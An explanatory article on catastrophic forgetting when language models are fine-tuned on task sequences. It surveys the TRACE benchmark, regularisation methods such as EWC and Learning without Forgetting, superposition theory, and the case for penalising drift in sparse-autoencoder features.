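# Sparse autoencoder features as a regularisation target during fine-tuning

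## Background: forgetting, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on new data. In *SAE-FD*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Vicuna-7B, an open language model with about seven billion parameters, on eight tasks in a row and did nothing to protect the earlier ones. The third task was to summarise meeting transcripts. Just after learning it, the model scored 62.6 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries. After five more tasks, which covered Python code, school science, arithmetic and German news, it scored 16.0.

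Training on those five tasks made the summaries worse, though none of the tasks required it, because the model uses one set of weights for every task and each round of training changes them to suit the current data. McCloskey and Cohen described this effect in simple layered networks in 1989. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Kemker, McClure and colleagues, 2017) attributes it to a conflict between keeping old abilities (stability) and being able to learn new ones (plasticity). Large changes to the weights disrupt what the network already represents, but a network whose weights barely change learns little.

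### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning further trains a network that has already learned from a large general corpus. Each step adjusts the pretrained weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) in the new examples. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and learns a correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows, so that a layer with input $x$ computes

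$$y = W_0x + BAx.$$

The rank $r$ is small. Zhang and colleagues used $r = 8$, which gives the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix 65,536 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at the first step. Freezing $W_0$ does not prevent forgetting, because the correction also applies to inputs from old tasks. Fitting it to the latest task can therefore change the layer's output on those inputs.

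### The TRACE benchmark and its two scores

The eight tasks come from TRACE, a benchmark that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built for continual learning, which means learning tasks in sequence without forgetting the earlier ones. They looked for datasets that were hard, varied and unlikely to have been used to train existing models, and drew 5,000 training and 2,000 test examples from each. The model is trained on the tasks in a fixed order. The scores below are from the unprotected Vicuna-7B run.

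| Order | Dataset | Task | Score just after learning | Score after all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C-STANCE | Stance of Chinese social-media posts | 51.0 | 43.4 |
| 2 | FOMC | Hawkish or dovish tone in US central bank texts | 70.8 | 49.6 |
| 3 | MeetingBank | Summaries of city council meetings | 62.6 | 16.0 |
| 4 | Py150 | Next line of a Python program | 46.6 | 36.5 |
| 5 | ScienceQA | School science questions | 80.0 | 71.4 |
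| 6 | NumGLUE-cm | Arithmetic problems that draw on common sense | 44.4 | 33.3 |
| 7 | NumGLUE-ds | A second set of arithmetic problems | 54.2 | 51.4 |
| 8 | 20Minuten | Simplified German news | 19.9 | 19.9 |

Two numbers usually summarise such a run. Write $a_{i,t}$ for the score on task $t$ after the model has trained through task $i$, and $T$ for the number of tasks. Average accuracy (AA) is the mean score over all tasks at the end, and backward transfer (BWT) is the mean change since each task was learned:

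$$\mathrm{AA} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{T,t}, \qquad \mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,t} - a_{t,t}\right).$$

Suppose a model learns three tasks and scores 60, 70 and 50 on them just after learning each, and 45, 64 and 50 at the end. Its AA is 53. The first task lost 15 points and the second lost 6, so BWT is −10.5. BWT excludes the last task because no training follows it. For the run in the table, AA is 40.2 and BWT is −15.4.

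A negative BWT means forgetting. A BWT near zero is no achievement on its own, since a model that learned nothing from any task would also have nothing to lose, and AA is there to expose that. Both are averages, too. In the table the meeting summaries lost 46.6 points and the second arithmetic set only 2.8. (Wang and colleagues call AA "overall performance". Their printed formula for BWT divides by $T$, but the values in their tables match division by $T-1$.)

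The collapse on meeting summaries also occurred when Wang and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B on the same sequence with LoRA. Its MeetingBank score fell from 50 to 7. Exact values are harder to compare between papers because Zhang and colleagues tested on 500 examples per task, while Wang and colleagues used 2,000, and the two groups scored the German task with different measures. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) adds a second task order, which begins with the arithmetic sets and ends with ScienceQA.

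A fall in a TRACE score can also have more than one cause. In the full fine-tuning of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, another open model, the score on the central bank task fell from 66 to 0 after training on ScienceQA, then rose to 60 after training on arithmetic. The model probably gave its answers in the wrong form temporarily, since it is very unlikely to have lost the ability to tell hawkish from dovish sentences and regained it from word problems.

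Neither AA nor BWT measures abilities that the model had before the sequence began. Wang and colleagues measured some of these abilities separately. The same LLaMA model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 26.1 to 3.5 after full fine-tuning on the eight tasks.

On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, they found that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning, with an AA of 12.7 against 48.7 and a BWT of −45.7 against −8.3. They concluded that full fine-tuning should be prioritised when the sequence of tasks is the main concern. But their LoRA runs used a learning rate ten times as high and more passes over several of the datasets, so the gap can't be attributed to the low-rank correction alone.

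### Where a penalty can act

*From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) sorts the remedies for forgetting into replay, which reuses old data; architectural methods, which give each task its own parameters; and regularisation. Regularisation methods keep the network's structure and add a term to the training loss that grows as the model departs from an earlier version of itself. They differ in what they compare between the two versions.

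Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compared weights. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), trains a network on task B after task A by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{EWC}}(w) = \mathcal{L}_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - \bar{w}_i)^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the loss on the new task, $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $\bar{w}_i$ is its value at the end of task A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The importance score $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, and it estimates how sharply the loss on task A curves upward as that weight moves. The penalty pulls each weight back toward $\bar{w}_i$, more strongly when $F_i$ is larger. Moving a weight with $F_i = 10$ adds a hundred times as much penalty as moving one with $F_i = 0.1$ by the same amount.

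EWC has to hold important weights more stiffly than others. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different way for each task. When every weight was held equally stiffly, the network still performed fairly well on task A but could not learn task B properly. With EWC, it retained task A and learned task B. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found much less forgetting too, but slightly less efficient learning of new tasks. These networks are far smaller than language models, for which EWC also requires a lot of storage. Ning and colleagues needed 6.5 GB per task to store the old weights and their importance scores.

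Another way to reduce forgetting is to penalise changes in a network's outputs. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) ran the images of a new task through the old network before training and recorded the probabilities it gave to the old classes. These probabilities served as distillation targets, which are values from an earlier model that the new model is penalised for departing from. To make small probabilities count for more, Li and Hoiem took the square root of each and rescaled the results to sum to 1, which turns 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 into 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The method needs no data from the old task. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that the new images may represent the old task poorly, but in their experiments the penalty still preserved performance on the old task well.

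Hidden states lie between a network's weights and its outputs. A hidden state is the dense vector of activations at one layer for one input position, and in a model the size of Vicuna-7B it has 4,096 entries. Drift is the difference between the hidden states that an earlier copy of the model and the current one produce for the same input. Less Forgetting Learning, an early method, discouraged drift in the representation that all tasks share and kept the old output layer fixed. Li and Hoiem found that it did worse than their own method on the new task.

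Some methods that penalise drift measure it on the current task's data. Others store a few inputs from each old task, each paired with the earlier model's internal state on that input. These pairs are called anchors.

Replay also keeps old examples, but trains on them again. It works well when those examples are available. When Wang and colleagues mixed in a tenth of the earlier data and some general instruction data, Vicuna-7B finished with an AA of 55.3 and a BWT of +0.2, compared with 49.2 and −8.4 for full fine-tuning without replay. But replay did not preserve LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's existing mathematical ability, and its GSM8K score still fell to 3.0. Old data are also not always available, as Li and Hoiem point out, because they may be unrecorded, proprietary or too cumbersome to reuse.

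### Features and superposition

A penalty on raw hidden states compares two lists of numbers whose individual entries seldom have a clear meaning. Interpretability research, which studies what networks compute internally, instead describes hidden states in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in German, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. When several features are present, the hidden state is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly that feature is active.

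The definition of a feature is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and tentatively chose properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The idea that features correspond to directions is also a modelling assumption. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated shape than a single line.

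In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions overlap. This is useful when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five. The drawback is interference, in which activity in one feature produces a weak signal for others whose directions overlap with it. The network has to filter out this noise or tolerate it. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how far their small networks resemble real ones.

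Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. If a model represents far more features than it has neurons, some features have to share neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

### Sparse autoencoders

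A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this packing. It takes a hidden state, rewrites it as a much longer vector in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds the original from that vector. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, with $h$ for the hidden state, the encoder and decoder are

$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

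Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one feature. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is that feature's direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. The SAEs of Zhang and colleagues turn 4,096 numbers into 32,768. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda S(f),$$

where the first term measures the error of the reconstruction and $S$ penalises vectors with too many active features. The two aims pull against each other, because a reconstruction from fewer features is normally a worse one.

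The pre-activation is $W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}$, and the function $\sigma$ determines which features are active. For example, four features might have pre-activations of 0.2, 1.5, −0.3 and 0.9.

- A ReLU encoder keeps every positive value, here 0.2, 1.5 and 0.9.
- A gated encoder makes the decision in one pathway and computes the size of the activation in another.
- A TopK encoder keeps the $K$ largest values, so with $K = 2$ it keeps 1.5 and 0.9.
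- A JumpReLU encoder keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. A threshold of 0.5 for all four would again leave 1.5 and 0.9.

The newer designs address small activations like the 0.2, which may be noise. A ReLU encoder can remove it by lowering the bias by 0.5, but this also shrinks the two genuine activations to 1.0 and 0.4. The usual penalty for ReLU and gated SAEs also shrinks activations, because it is the L1 norm, the sum of the activations, and so reduces their size as well as their number. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead trained their JumpReLU SAEs with the L0 norm, which counts the active features. A count gives no gradient for adjusting the thresholds, so they estimated one from the pre-activations close to each threshold. TopK needs no penalty because $K$ fixes the number of active features.

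The language model stays frozen while the SAE trains, without labels, on hidden states collected from a large body of text. Researchers then interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, or by adding its direction to the hidden state and observing what the model does, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application to language models, found that SAE features were easier to interpret and closer to having a single meaning than features from comparable methods.

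SAEs came out of interpretability research, but the idea that sparse representations might reduce forgetting is older. Kemker and colleagues list several networks based on this idea, some from the 1980s and 1990s, and cite a 1995 warning that sparsity can impair generalisation and the learning of new tasks.

The 2026 proposal uses a frozen SAE to encode the hidden states of both an earlier model and the model being trained, and penalises drift between their feature activations. Its proponents argue that separate tasks overlap less in sparse features than in raw hidden states, so protecting one task should interfere less with learning the next.

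## How learning a new task damages older features

The case for protecting sparse features begins with interference inside a single network. Elhage and colleagues analysed a small linear network that compresses features into fewer dimensions and then rebuilds them. If $\phi_i$ is the vector that represents feature $i$ and $I_i$ is the feature's importance, the loss behaves like

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert\phi_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2.$$

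The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second sum is the interference, which grows as feature vectors overlap. A linear network never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions, because the added interference cancels the benefit. If the output has a ReLU and only one feature is active, the ReLU removes any negative signal that feature produces in the others, so features that rarely occur together can share a dimension with little interference.

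Elhage and colleagues trained each of these networks once, on a fixed mixture of features, so their loss formula does not describe forgetting. Extended to forgetting, the idea is that if two features share a direction, training that alters one for a new task should also alter the other. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) claims that changing one feature inevitably perturbs others. Its evidence is activation steering, in which researchers add a concept's direction to a hidden state and often shift unrelated concepts as well. But steering edits the hidden state directly, whereas fine-tuning edits weights, and whether that disturbs an old feature depends on the gradient.

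*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, because polysemantic neurons can have other causes and dictionary-learning methods can find interpretable features without superposition. Overlap between features also need not be harmful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress records of which words occur in passages of internet text. The networks assigned overlapping directions to words that tend to appear together, so that the signal leaking from one active word reinforced the others.

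### Feature vectors, readouts and allocated capacity

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, worked out what gradient descent does to old features in a model simple enough to solve, which they call the feature-reader model. Its input is a list of feature activations $f_1, \dots, f_n$, so the features are known from the start. As before, the scaled feature vectors add up to the hidden state $h$, and a readout vector $w$ turns it into a prediction:

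$$h = \sum_i f_i\,\phi_i, \qquad \hat{y} = w\cdot h.$$

Each task has its own readout. Training on task B changes the feature vectors and task B's readout, but not task A's readout.

To measure how cleanly the hidden state represents a feature, Masip and colleagues use its allocated capacity,

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2},$$

where the sum includes feature $i$ itself. The definition comes from Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, and it is the same quantity that Elhage and colleagues call a feature's dimensionality. It runs from 0, for a feature the network ignores, to 1, for a feature whose vector is at right angles to all the others. The capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than its number of dimensions. Two features stored as exact opposites along one line have a capacity of one half each.

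Suppose a layer has two dimensions and two features, with vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, so the first feature's capacity is $1/(1 + 0.6^2)$, or about 0.74. Halving the first vector to (0.5, 0) reduces its dot product with itself to 0.25 and with the second vector to 0.3. The first feature's capacity then falls to $0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.09)$, or about 0.41, while the second feature's capacity rises from 0.74 to 0.92. If the two vectors had been at right angles, halving the first would have left both capacities at 1.

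For uncorrelated features of equal variance, Scherlis and colleagues show that a feature's allocated capacity is the squared correlation between its true activation and the value obtained by reading the hidden state along its own vector. Capacity describes only that readout, and others can do better. In the example, the readout (1, −0.75) gives 1 on the first vector and 0 on the second, so it recovers the first feature perfectly even though the two vectors overlap. This pair is an exception to Masip and colleagues' statement that a perfect linear readout requires a capacity of 1. The statement is reasonable when features outnumber dimensions, because a readout then usually cannot be orthogonal to every vector except the one it is meant to read.

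Nonlinear readouts can recover still more. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two features share a single dimension. No linear readout explains more than half the variance of each, but a readout with a ReLU explains nearly all of it once the features are sparse enough. A fall in capacity is therefore a warning sign, but how much damage it does depends on the readout applied to the layer.

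### Overlap, fading and misalignment

Training can rotate a feature vector or change its length. Masip and colleagues trace forgetting to these two changes, which can do damage in three ways.

Overlap increases when a vector rotates toward another one. Both features lose capacity, and each adds more noise to the reading of the other.

A feature fades when its vector gets shorter. If the length reaches zero, the layer no longer represents the feature. Fading lowers a feature's capacity only if the feature already overlaps with others, as in the example above, where the overlapping neighbour outweighed the shortened vector. A feature can also lose capacity without changing, if an overlapping neighbour grows longer.

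Readout misalignment occurs when the feature vectors change but the readout stays the same. If the first vector in the earlier example shrinks to (0.5, 0), the readout (1, −0.75) gives half the first feature's true strength. If the second vector rotates from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), the same readout picks up 0.35 of the second feature instead of none. In both cases, the hidden state still contains everything needed to recover the first feature, so refitting the readout would repair the loss. Misalignment is therefore the least serious of the three in principle, but in practice nobody refits the old readouts after fine-tuning, so a user sees the same drop in score.

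### What a gradient step does to an old feature

The central result of Masip and colleagues is a formula for how training on task B moves each feature vector. They use the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{y}-y)^2$, where $y$ is the correct answer, and a step size $\eta$. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi_i] = -\eta\Big(\sum_j \gamma_j\,M_{ij} - \beta_i\Big)\,w.$$

In the bracket, $\gamma_j = w\cdot\phi_j$ measures how strongly task B's readout responds to feature $j$, and $M_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]$ measures how often and how strongly features $i$ and $j$ are active together on task B. The contribution of feature $i$, $\beta_i = \mathbb{E}[y f_i]$, measures how well it predicts the right answer. The whole bracket equals the average of the prediction error multiplied by the feature's activation, $\mathbb{E}[(\hat{y}-y)f_i]$. Every feature vector therefore moves along the readout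 $w$ by an amount that depends on how active the feature was when the prediction was wrong.

If feature $i$ is never active on task B, then $f_i$ is always zero, so the bracket is zero and $\phi_i$ does not change. This is true even if $\phi_i$ overlaps with other feature vectors. The dot product $\phi_i\cdot\phi_j$ does not appear in the formula, because each feature vector in the model is a free parameter that training can adjust without changing the others.

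Suppose that, with the two vectors from before, task A uses only the first feature and task B only the second. Task B's readout is (0.5, 0.5), the second feature has activation 1, the correct answer is 1 and the step size is 0.1. The prediction is 0.7, so the error is −0.3, and the second vector moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.615, 0.815). The first vector stays at (1, 0). Its capacity falls from 0.735 to 0.726 because the second vector now overlaps with it more, but task A's performance does not change, because its inputs never activate the second feature and its readout is the same. If the first feature had also been active on task B with activation 1, the prediction would have been 1.2 and both vectors would have moved by −0.01 in each coordinate.

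An old task therefore fares best when the new task activates an entirely separate set of features. This condition concerns which features are active, and it is easy to confuse with a condition on directions because researchers describe both as overlap between tasks.

Forgetting is worst when the new task activates the old features but uses them differently. A feature for grass might count toward the correct class in the first task and against it in the second. The error on the second task is then large and closely tied to that feature, so the update is also large. Masip and colleagues single out another case, in which the feature is active on the second task but predicts nothing there. Nothing in the new loss keeps the feature readable, so training can shrink or rotate its vector in whatever way lowers that loss.

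Even in the best case, weight decay shrinks the vectors of inactive features, because it shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. Adding readouts increases the risk to features that stay active. With one readout in a layer of $m$ dimensions, the new task does not read an active feature if its vector lies in the $m-1$ dimensions at right angles to that readout. With $p$ readouts, there may be only $m-p$ such dimensions.

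### Why shared weights weaken the protection

In a real network, all the layers below compute each feature's vector, using weights that every feature shares. The network therefore does not store a separate, adjustable vector for each feature.

Adding one layer to the model is enough to show the consequence. Let the first layer represent feature $i$ as a vector $u_i$, and let a matrix $V$ turn it into $\phi_i = Vu_i$. When only feature $j$ is active, a gradient step on $V$ changes the vector of feature $i$ by

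$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\,(\hat{y}-y)\,f_j\,(u_i\cdot u_j)\,w.$$

Feature $i$ moves even though it is inactive, in proportion to how much its vector in the layer below overlaps with the active feature's vector. If $V$ starts as the identity matrix, and $u_1$, $u_2$, the readout, the error and the step size are the same as before, the step on $V$ moves the active second feature by 0.015 in each coordinate and the inactive first feature by 0.009. The inactive feature stays fixed only if $u_1$ and $u_2$ are at right angles.

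Shared directions cause forgetting in this two-layer model but not in the one-layer model. The forgetting comes from overlap in the input to the weights being trained. LoRA has the same problem because its correction is also a matrix.

Masip and colleagues do not derive this formula, but they conjecture more broadly that fading is the more common kind of damage in deep networks when tasks conflict. A change to any layer can disturb features in all the layers above it, so preserving a feature's direction requires every layer to stay consistent with the rest, while any one layer can shorten the vector on its own.

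### Experiments with known features

To test these predictions, Masip and colleagues trained the feature-reader model on five synthetic regression tasks in turn. The layer had 80 features and 20 dimensions. Each feature was inactive on 90 per cent of inputs, and each task had five readouts. They compared two extremes. In one, all 80 features could be active on every task, but only a task's own features helped predict its answers. In the other, each task activated a separate set of features.

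The tasks with shared features showed the most forgetting, because their features both faded and overlapped more. The old readouts also responded more strongly than before to features irrelevant to their tasks. Adding readouts worsened the loss of capacity.

Depth was harmful with both shared and separate features. Masip and colleagues added layers without nonlinearities, so the deeper networks could compute only what the shallow one could. With shared features, the old features lost most of their capacity in the deeper networks. With separate features, they lost little capacity, but the networks still forgot the old task because the feature vectors had grown longer and the old readouts, fitted to shorter vectors, gave the wrong values. One would expect this forgetting when weights are shared, though here it came from misalignment rather than fading.

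A further experiment varied how many features the tasks shared and how far the tasks agreed on what those features predicted. Forgetting, measured as the fraction of the original performance lost, was close to zero when the tasks shared no features. When they shared all their features, it was 0.21 if the tasks agreed completely, 0.33 if the features predicted the opposite in the new task, and 0.36 in between, where the old features carried no information about the new task.

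They also measured how much performance a linear readout could still extract from the changed hidden states. When the tasks shared all their features and agreed, the readout could recover almost all of the lost performance, so nearly all of the 0.21 loss came from misalignment. When the tasks shared half their features and agreed halfway, forgetting fell from 0.26 to 0.12. Complete disagreement left a loss of 0.16, which measuring capacity alone would not have revealed, because the feature vectors had become longer and their capacity had risen. The new task had rearranged the vectors, so noise that used to cancel in the old task's readout no longer did.

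### A vision transformer on Split CIFAR-10

The features in a trained network are unknown, so Masip and colleagues estimated them with a crosscoder. This is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that encodes the hidden states of several models into one shared list of features and has a separate decoder for each model. If feature 12 has a long decoder vector for the model saved after the first task and a short one for the model saved after the fifth, the feature has faded.

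In one experiment, researchers trained a small vision transformer on Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten classes of images into five tasks of two classes each, beginning with dogs and trucks. Each task had its own output layer. The researchers then tracked the five most important features of each task as the model learned the later tasks.

Accuracy on old tasks fell, but overlap hardly changed. Capacity stayed largely stable after all vectors were rescaled to the same length so that only their directions mattered. The vectors became shorter, and the old output layers responded less to them. Weight decay can't explain this, because it was switched off. The old features also remained active on the new tasks while their contributions changed, which is close to the worst case in the theory.

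Next, Masip and colleagues tried to repair the misalignment by building a new output layer for each old task from the current decoder vectors, weighted by how important each feature had been originally. Accuracy returned for the first task, which shared features with the second, but barely improved for the others. They concluded that fading was the main cause and that the apparent misalignment was mostly a by-product of it.

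That conclusion depends heavily on the crosscoder. Its training loss penalises long decoder vectors, which could exaggerate the fading of features that only some of the models use. It had 192 features for 128 dimensions, so it could not have revealed very dense packing. The repair used only the features the crosscoder had found, so it could also fail because the crosscoder had missed some. Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary. They found that features in two earlier layers gained capacity during training, which conflicts with older reports that early layers stay roughly constant.

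Overlap appeared to matter more when all ten classes shared one output layer, a set-up known as class-incremental learning. Feature lengths and readout responses fell less sharply, while the capacity of the rescaled vectors was more sensitive to new tasks. The theory offers one possible reason for the difference between the two set-ups. When the output layer is shared, the correct output for every old class is zero on every new image, so training pushes features that are active on the new images away from the old readouts. With the usual classification loss, this pressure is proportional to the probability the network assigns to the old classes, so it nearly vanishes once the network assigns almost all probability to the new ones.

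A language model is arguably closer to the shared set-up, since its outputs come from the same token vocabulary on every task. So although overlap played a small role in the first experiment, that may not be true of language models.

### Weak features that overlap with many others

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) also used artificial features in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, but passed them through a deep network. A frozen random network turned 50 sparse feature activations into a signal of 2,000 numbers, and a fixed rule assigned each example to one of 25 classes. The network under study received only this signal. In two of the versions they tested, it compressed the signal into nine or five numbers before classifying the example, which forced features to share directions. Each task used a separate set of features.

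Because they controlled the generator, Wasilewski and colleagues could switch on one feature at a time and record the hidden state $\phi_i$ that it produced. They tracked three measures:

- Representation strength $R_i$ is the length of $\phi_i$.
- Superposition strength $S_i$ is the sum of the squared projections of all other feature vectors onto the direction of $\phi_i$.
- Retention is the rate at which $R_i$ changes during training. A negative value means that the feature is fading.

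The first two combine into allocated capacity, since

$$C_i = \frac{R_i^2}{R_i^2 + S_i}.$$

In the two-vector example, $S_1$ is 0.36. A strength of 1 gives the capacity of 0.74, and a strength of 0.5 gives 0.41.

They then used a method named SINDy to search for an equation that predicts retention from strength, superposition and the time since the feature first appeared. SINDy starts with many candidate terms and keeps only the few that fit best. Weak features that overlapped heavily with others faded fastest. For strong features, more overlap made little difference, and in places the fitted equation even predicted slightly better retention with more overlap. Features were also most fragile soon after the network first learned them.

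Features that already had the least capacity were at the greatest risk of fading. This suggests a vicious circle, in which fading lowers a feature's capacity and low capacity makes further fading more likely. However, the equation describes an association and does not establish causation.

In the same experiment, sparser features overlapped more, as Elhage and colleagues had found, but they also tended to be represented more strongly and did not necessarily fade more, so greater superposition did not always bring more forgetting. Overlap grew during training and dipped briefly whenever a new task began.

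All of these networks trained with replay, so the old features kept receiving useful gradients, and the results describe features that were still being trained. Strong features might degrade more without replay. Because of replay, the fading of old features in this experiment is also not a clean test of what happens to inactive features, even though the tasks had separate features.

Retention is measured by the length of a vector, and Wasilewski and colleagues did not establish how closely it follows accuracy. The equations allowed terms up to the tenth power, and the selected terms varied from run to run. The sign of the main effect was more stable. Overlap harmed weak features more than strong ones.

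### Erased or only unreadable

Fading and misalignment can produce the same fall in accuracy, but only misalignment leaves the old features intact. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of what a network appears to forget is still there. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on sequences of two or ten tasks using plain fine-tuning, EWC, Learning without Forgetting (LwF), and DER++, which replays old examples along with the earlier network's outputs for them.

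The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 split into two tasks of five classes. The scores are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Method | First task, just after learning | First task, after the second | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 93.3 | 66.9 | 96.4 |
| EWC | 72.3 | 46.1 | 89.0 |
| DER++ | 93.4 | 85.6 | 96.5 |
| LwF | 91.4 | 90.8 | 95.3 |

EWC lost as much as plain fine-tuning here. It also scored only 72.3 on the first task, when there was nothing yet to protect, so its training settings were probably a poor fit.

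After each task, Filus and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's hidden states for that task's images. They kept the autoencoder fixed and used it to encode the hidden states that later versions of the network produced for the same kind of images. They counted a feature as active on a task if it exceeded its average activation on at least 5 per cent of the images. They called a feature "seemingly deleted" if it was active before further training and inactive afterwards.

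They tried to recover such features in two ways. First, they fitted a linear map from the later hidden states to the original ones, using training images from the old task, and ran the SAE on the mapped states. They called a feature recovered if it became active again. Second, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the later hidden states whether the feature would have been active in the original network. They counted a feature as lost only if it stayed inactive after the mapping and the classifier's F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was zero.

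Plain fine-tuning and EWC seemed to delete the most features. The linear map restored many of them, and for LwF on 40 tiny-ImageNet classes it left almost none deleted. No feature met the definition of lost. Filus and colleagues concluded that much of what looks like forgetting is a roughly linear shift in the hidden states, after which the old readouts no longer fit.

The absence of lost features is weaker evidence than it sounds. A classifier only has to identify a feature correctly on one image to avoid an F1 of zero. It may also be detecting a property that the network never learned. Shi and colleagues note that many properties of the input are linearly readable even from networks with random weights, so being able to predict a feature does not show that training preserved it. The linear map is more informative because it has to reproduce the original hidden states closely enough for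 the old SAE and the old readouts to work. By this test, some information did disappear. With every method except LwF, old readouts applied to the mapped states recovered most but not all of their accuracy, and the recoverable share declined slowly over ten tasks.

This appears to conflict with the vision transformer results, where repairing the readouts achieved little for most tasks, but the two repairs were very different. Filus and colleagues fitted a full linear map to old training images, while Masip and colleagues rebuilt an output layer from a few crosscoder features. The linear map can undo any linear change in the hidden states, including fading, as long as the features have not merged or vanished. A faded feature can therefore count as recoverable in the first study but damaged in the second. The networks also differed, so neither result shows how much a language model could recover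 after fine-tuning.

On the ten-task sequence, DER++ had the highest overall accuracy, but LwF preserved old features better. Features that seemed deleted were easier to predict after training with LwF than with DER++, although LwF learned each task less well. LwF preserved the features by penalising changes in the network's outputs, without using sparse features in training.

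## Why a penalty on sparse features might interfere less

A penalty on raw hidden states resists all drift equally. It holds back changes that would harm the old task, but also changes that the new task needs and that would do the old task no harm. The argument for sparse features is that they allow a more selective penalty. Zhang and colleagues and Ning and colleagues both make this argument, which has four steps:

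1. Different tasks use different features, at least in part. Summarising a council meeting and completing a Python program depend on different properties of the text.
2. The entries of a hidden state do not show which features the old task uses. An SAE does, because only a few of its features are active on any input.
3. A penalty can therefore cover the features that the old task uses and leave the rest free.
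4. The new task can learn by changing the free features, so protecting the old task costs less new learning.

The first step is an empirical claim, and Ning and colleagues have measurements that bear on it. The second assumes that the active features are the ones the task uses. This is only roughly true, because a feature can be active without affecting the answer, and a task can depend on a feature staying inactive. The fourth step is the weakest. A free feature still shares weights with protected ones, so training on the new task may be unable to change the free feature without changing them too. This is why a gradient step moved an inactive feature in the two-layer model above.

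Zhang and colleagues object to all the dense spaces in which earlier methods worked, including weights, gradients and outputs, whereas Ning and colleagues object mainly to weights. Ning and colleagues argue that each weight contributes to many unrelated concepts, so the importance score in EWC can't show whether a weight serves concept A, concept B or both. Protecting the weight for A then restricts B as well.

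### The network still computes with dense states

During training, the SAE's frozen encoder takes the hidden state as input, and the penalty uses its output. The next layer receives the same dense hidden state as it would without the SAE, and the SAE is not needed after training. The method does not make the network's own representation sparse, remove superposition or give each feature its own weights.

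The SAE only affects which drift adds to the loss. Let $\Delta h$ be the drift on an old input, $e_i$ the encoder's direction for feature $i$, and $A$ the set of features that were active on that input. With a ReLU encoder, and as long as those features stay active, the two squared errors are

$$\text{dense: } \lVert\Delta h\rVert^2, \qquad \text{active features only: } \sum_{i\in A}(e_i\cdot\Delta h)^2.$$

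The second penalty also applies to the dense hidden state, but it weights directions differently for each input. It penalises drift along the encoder directions of the active features, but not drift at right angles to all of them. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, an input with 100 active features would leave at least 3,996 dimensions in which the hidden state could drift without penalty.

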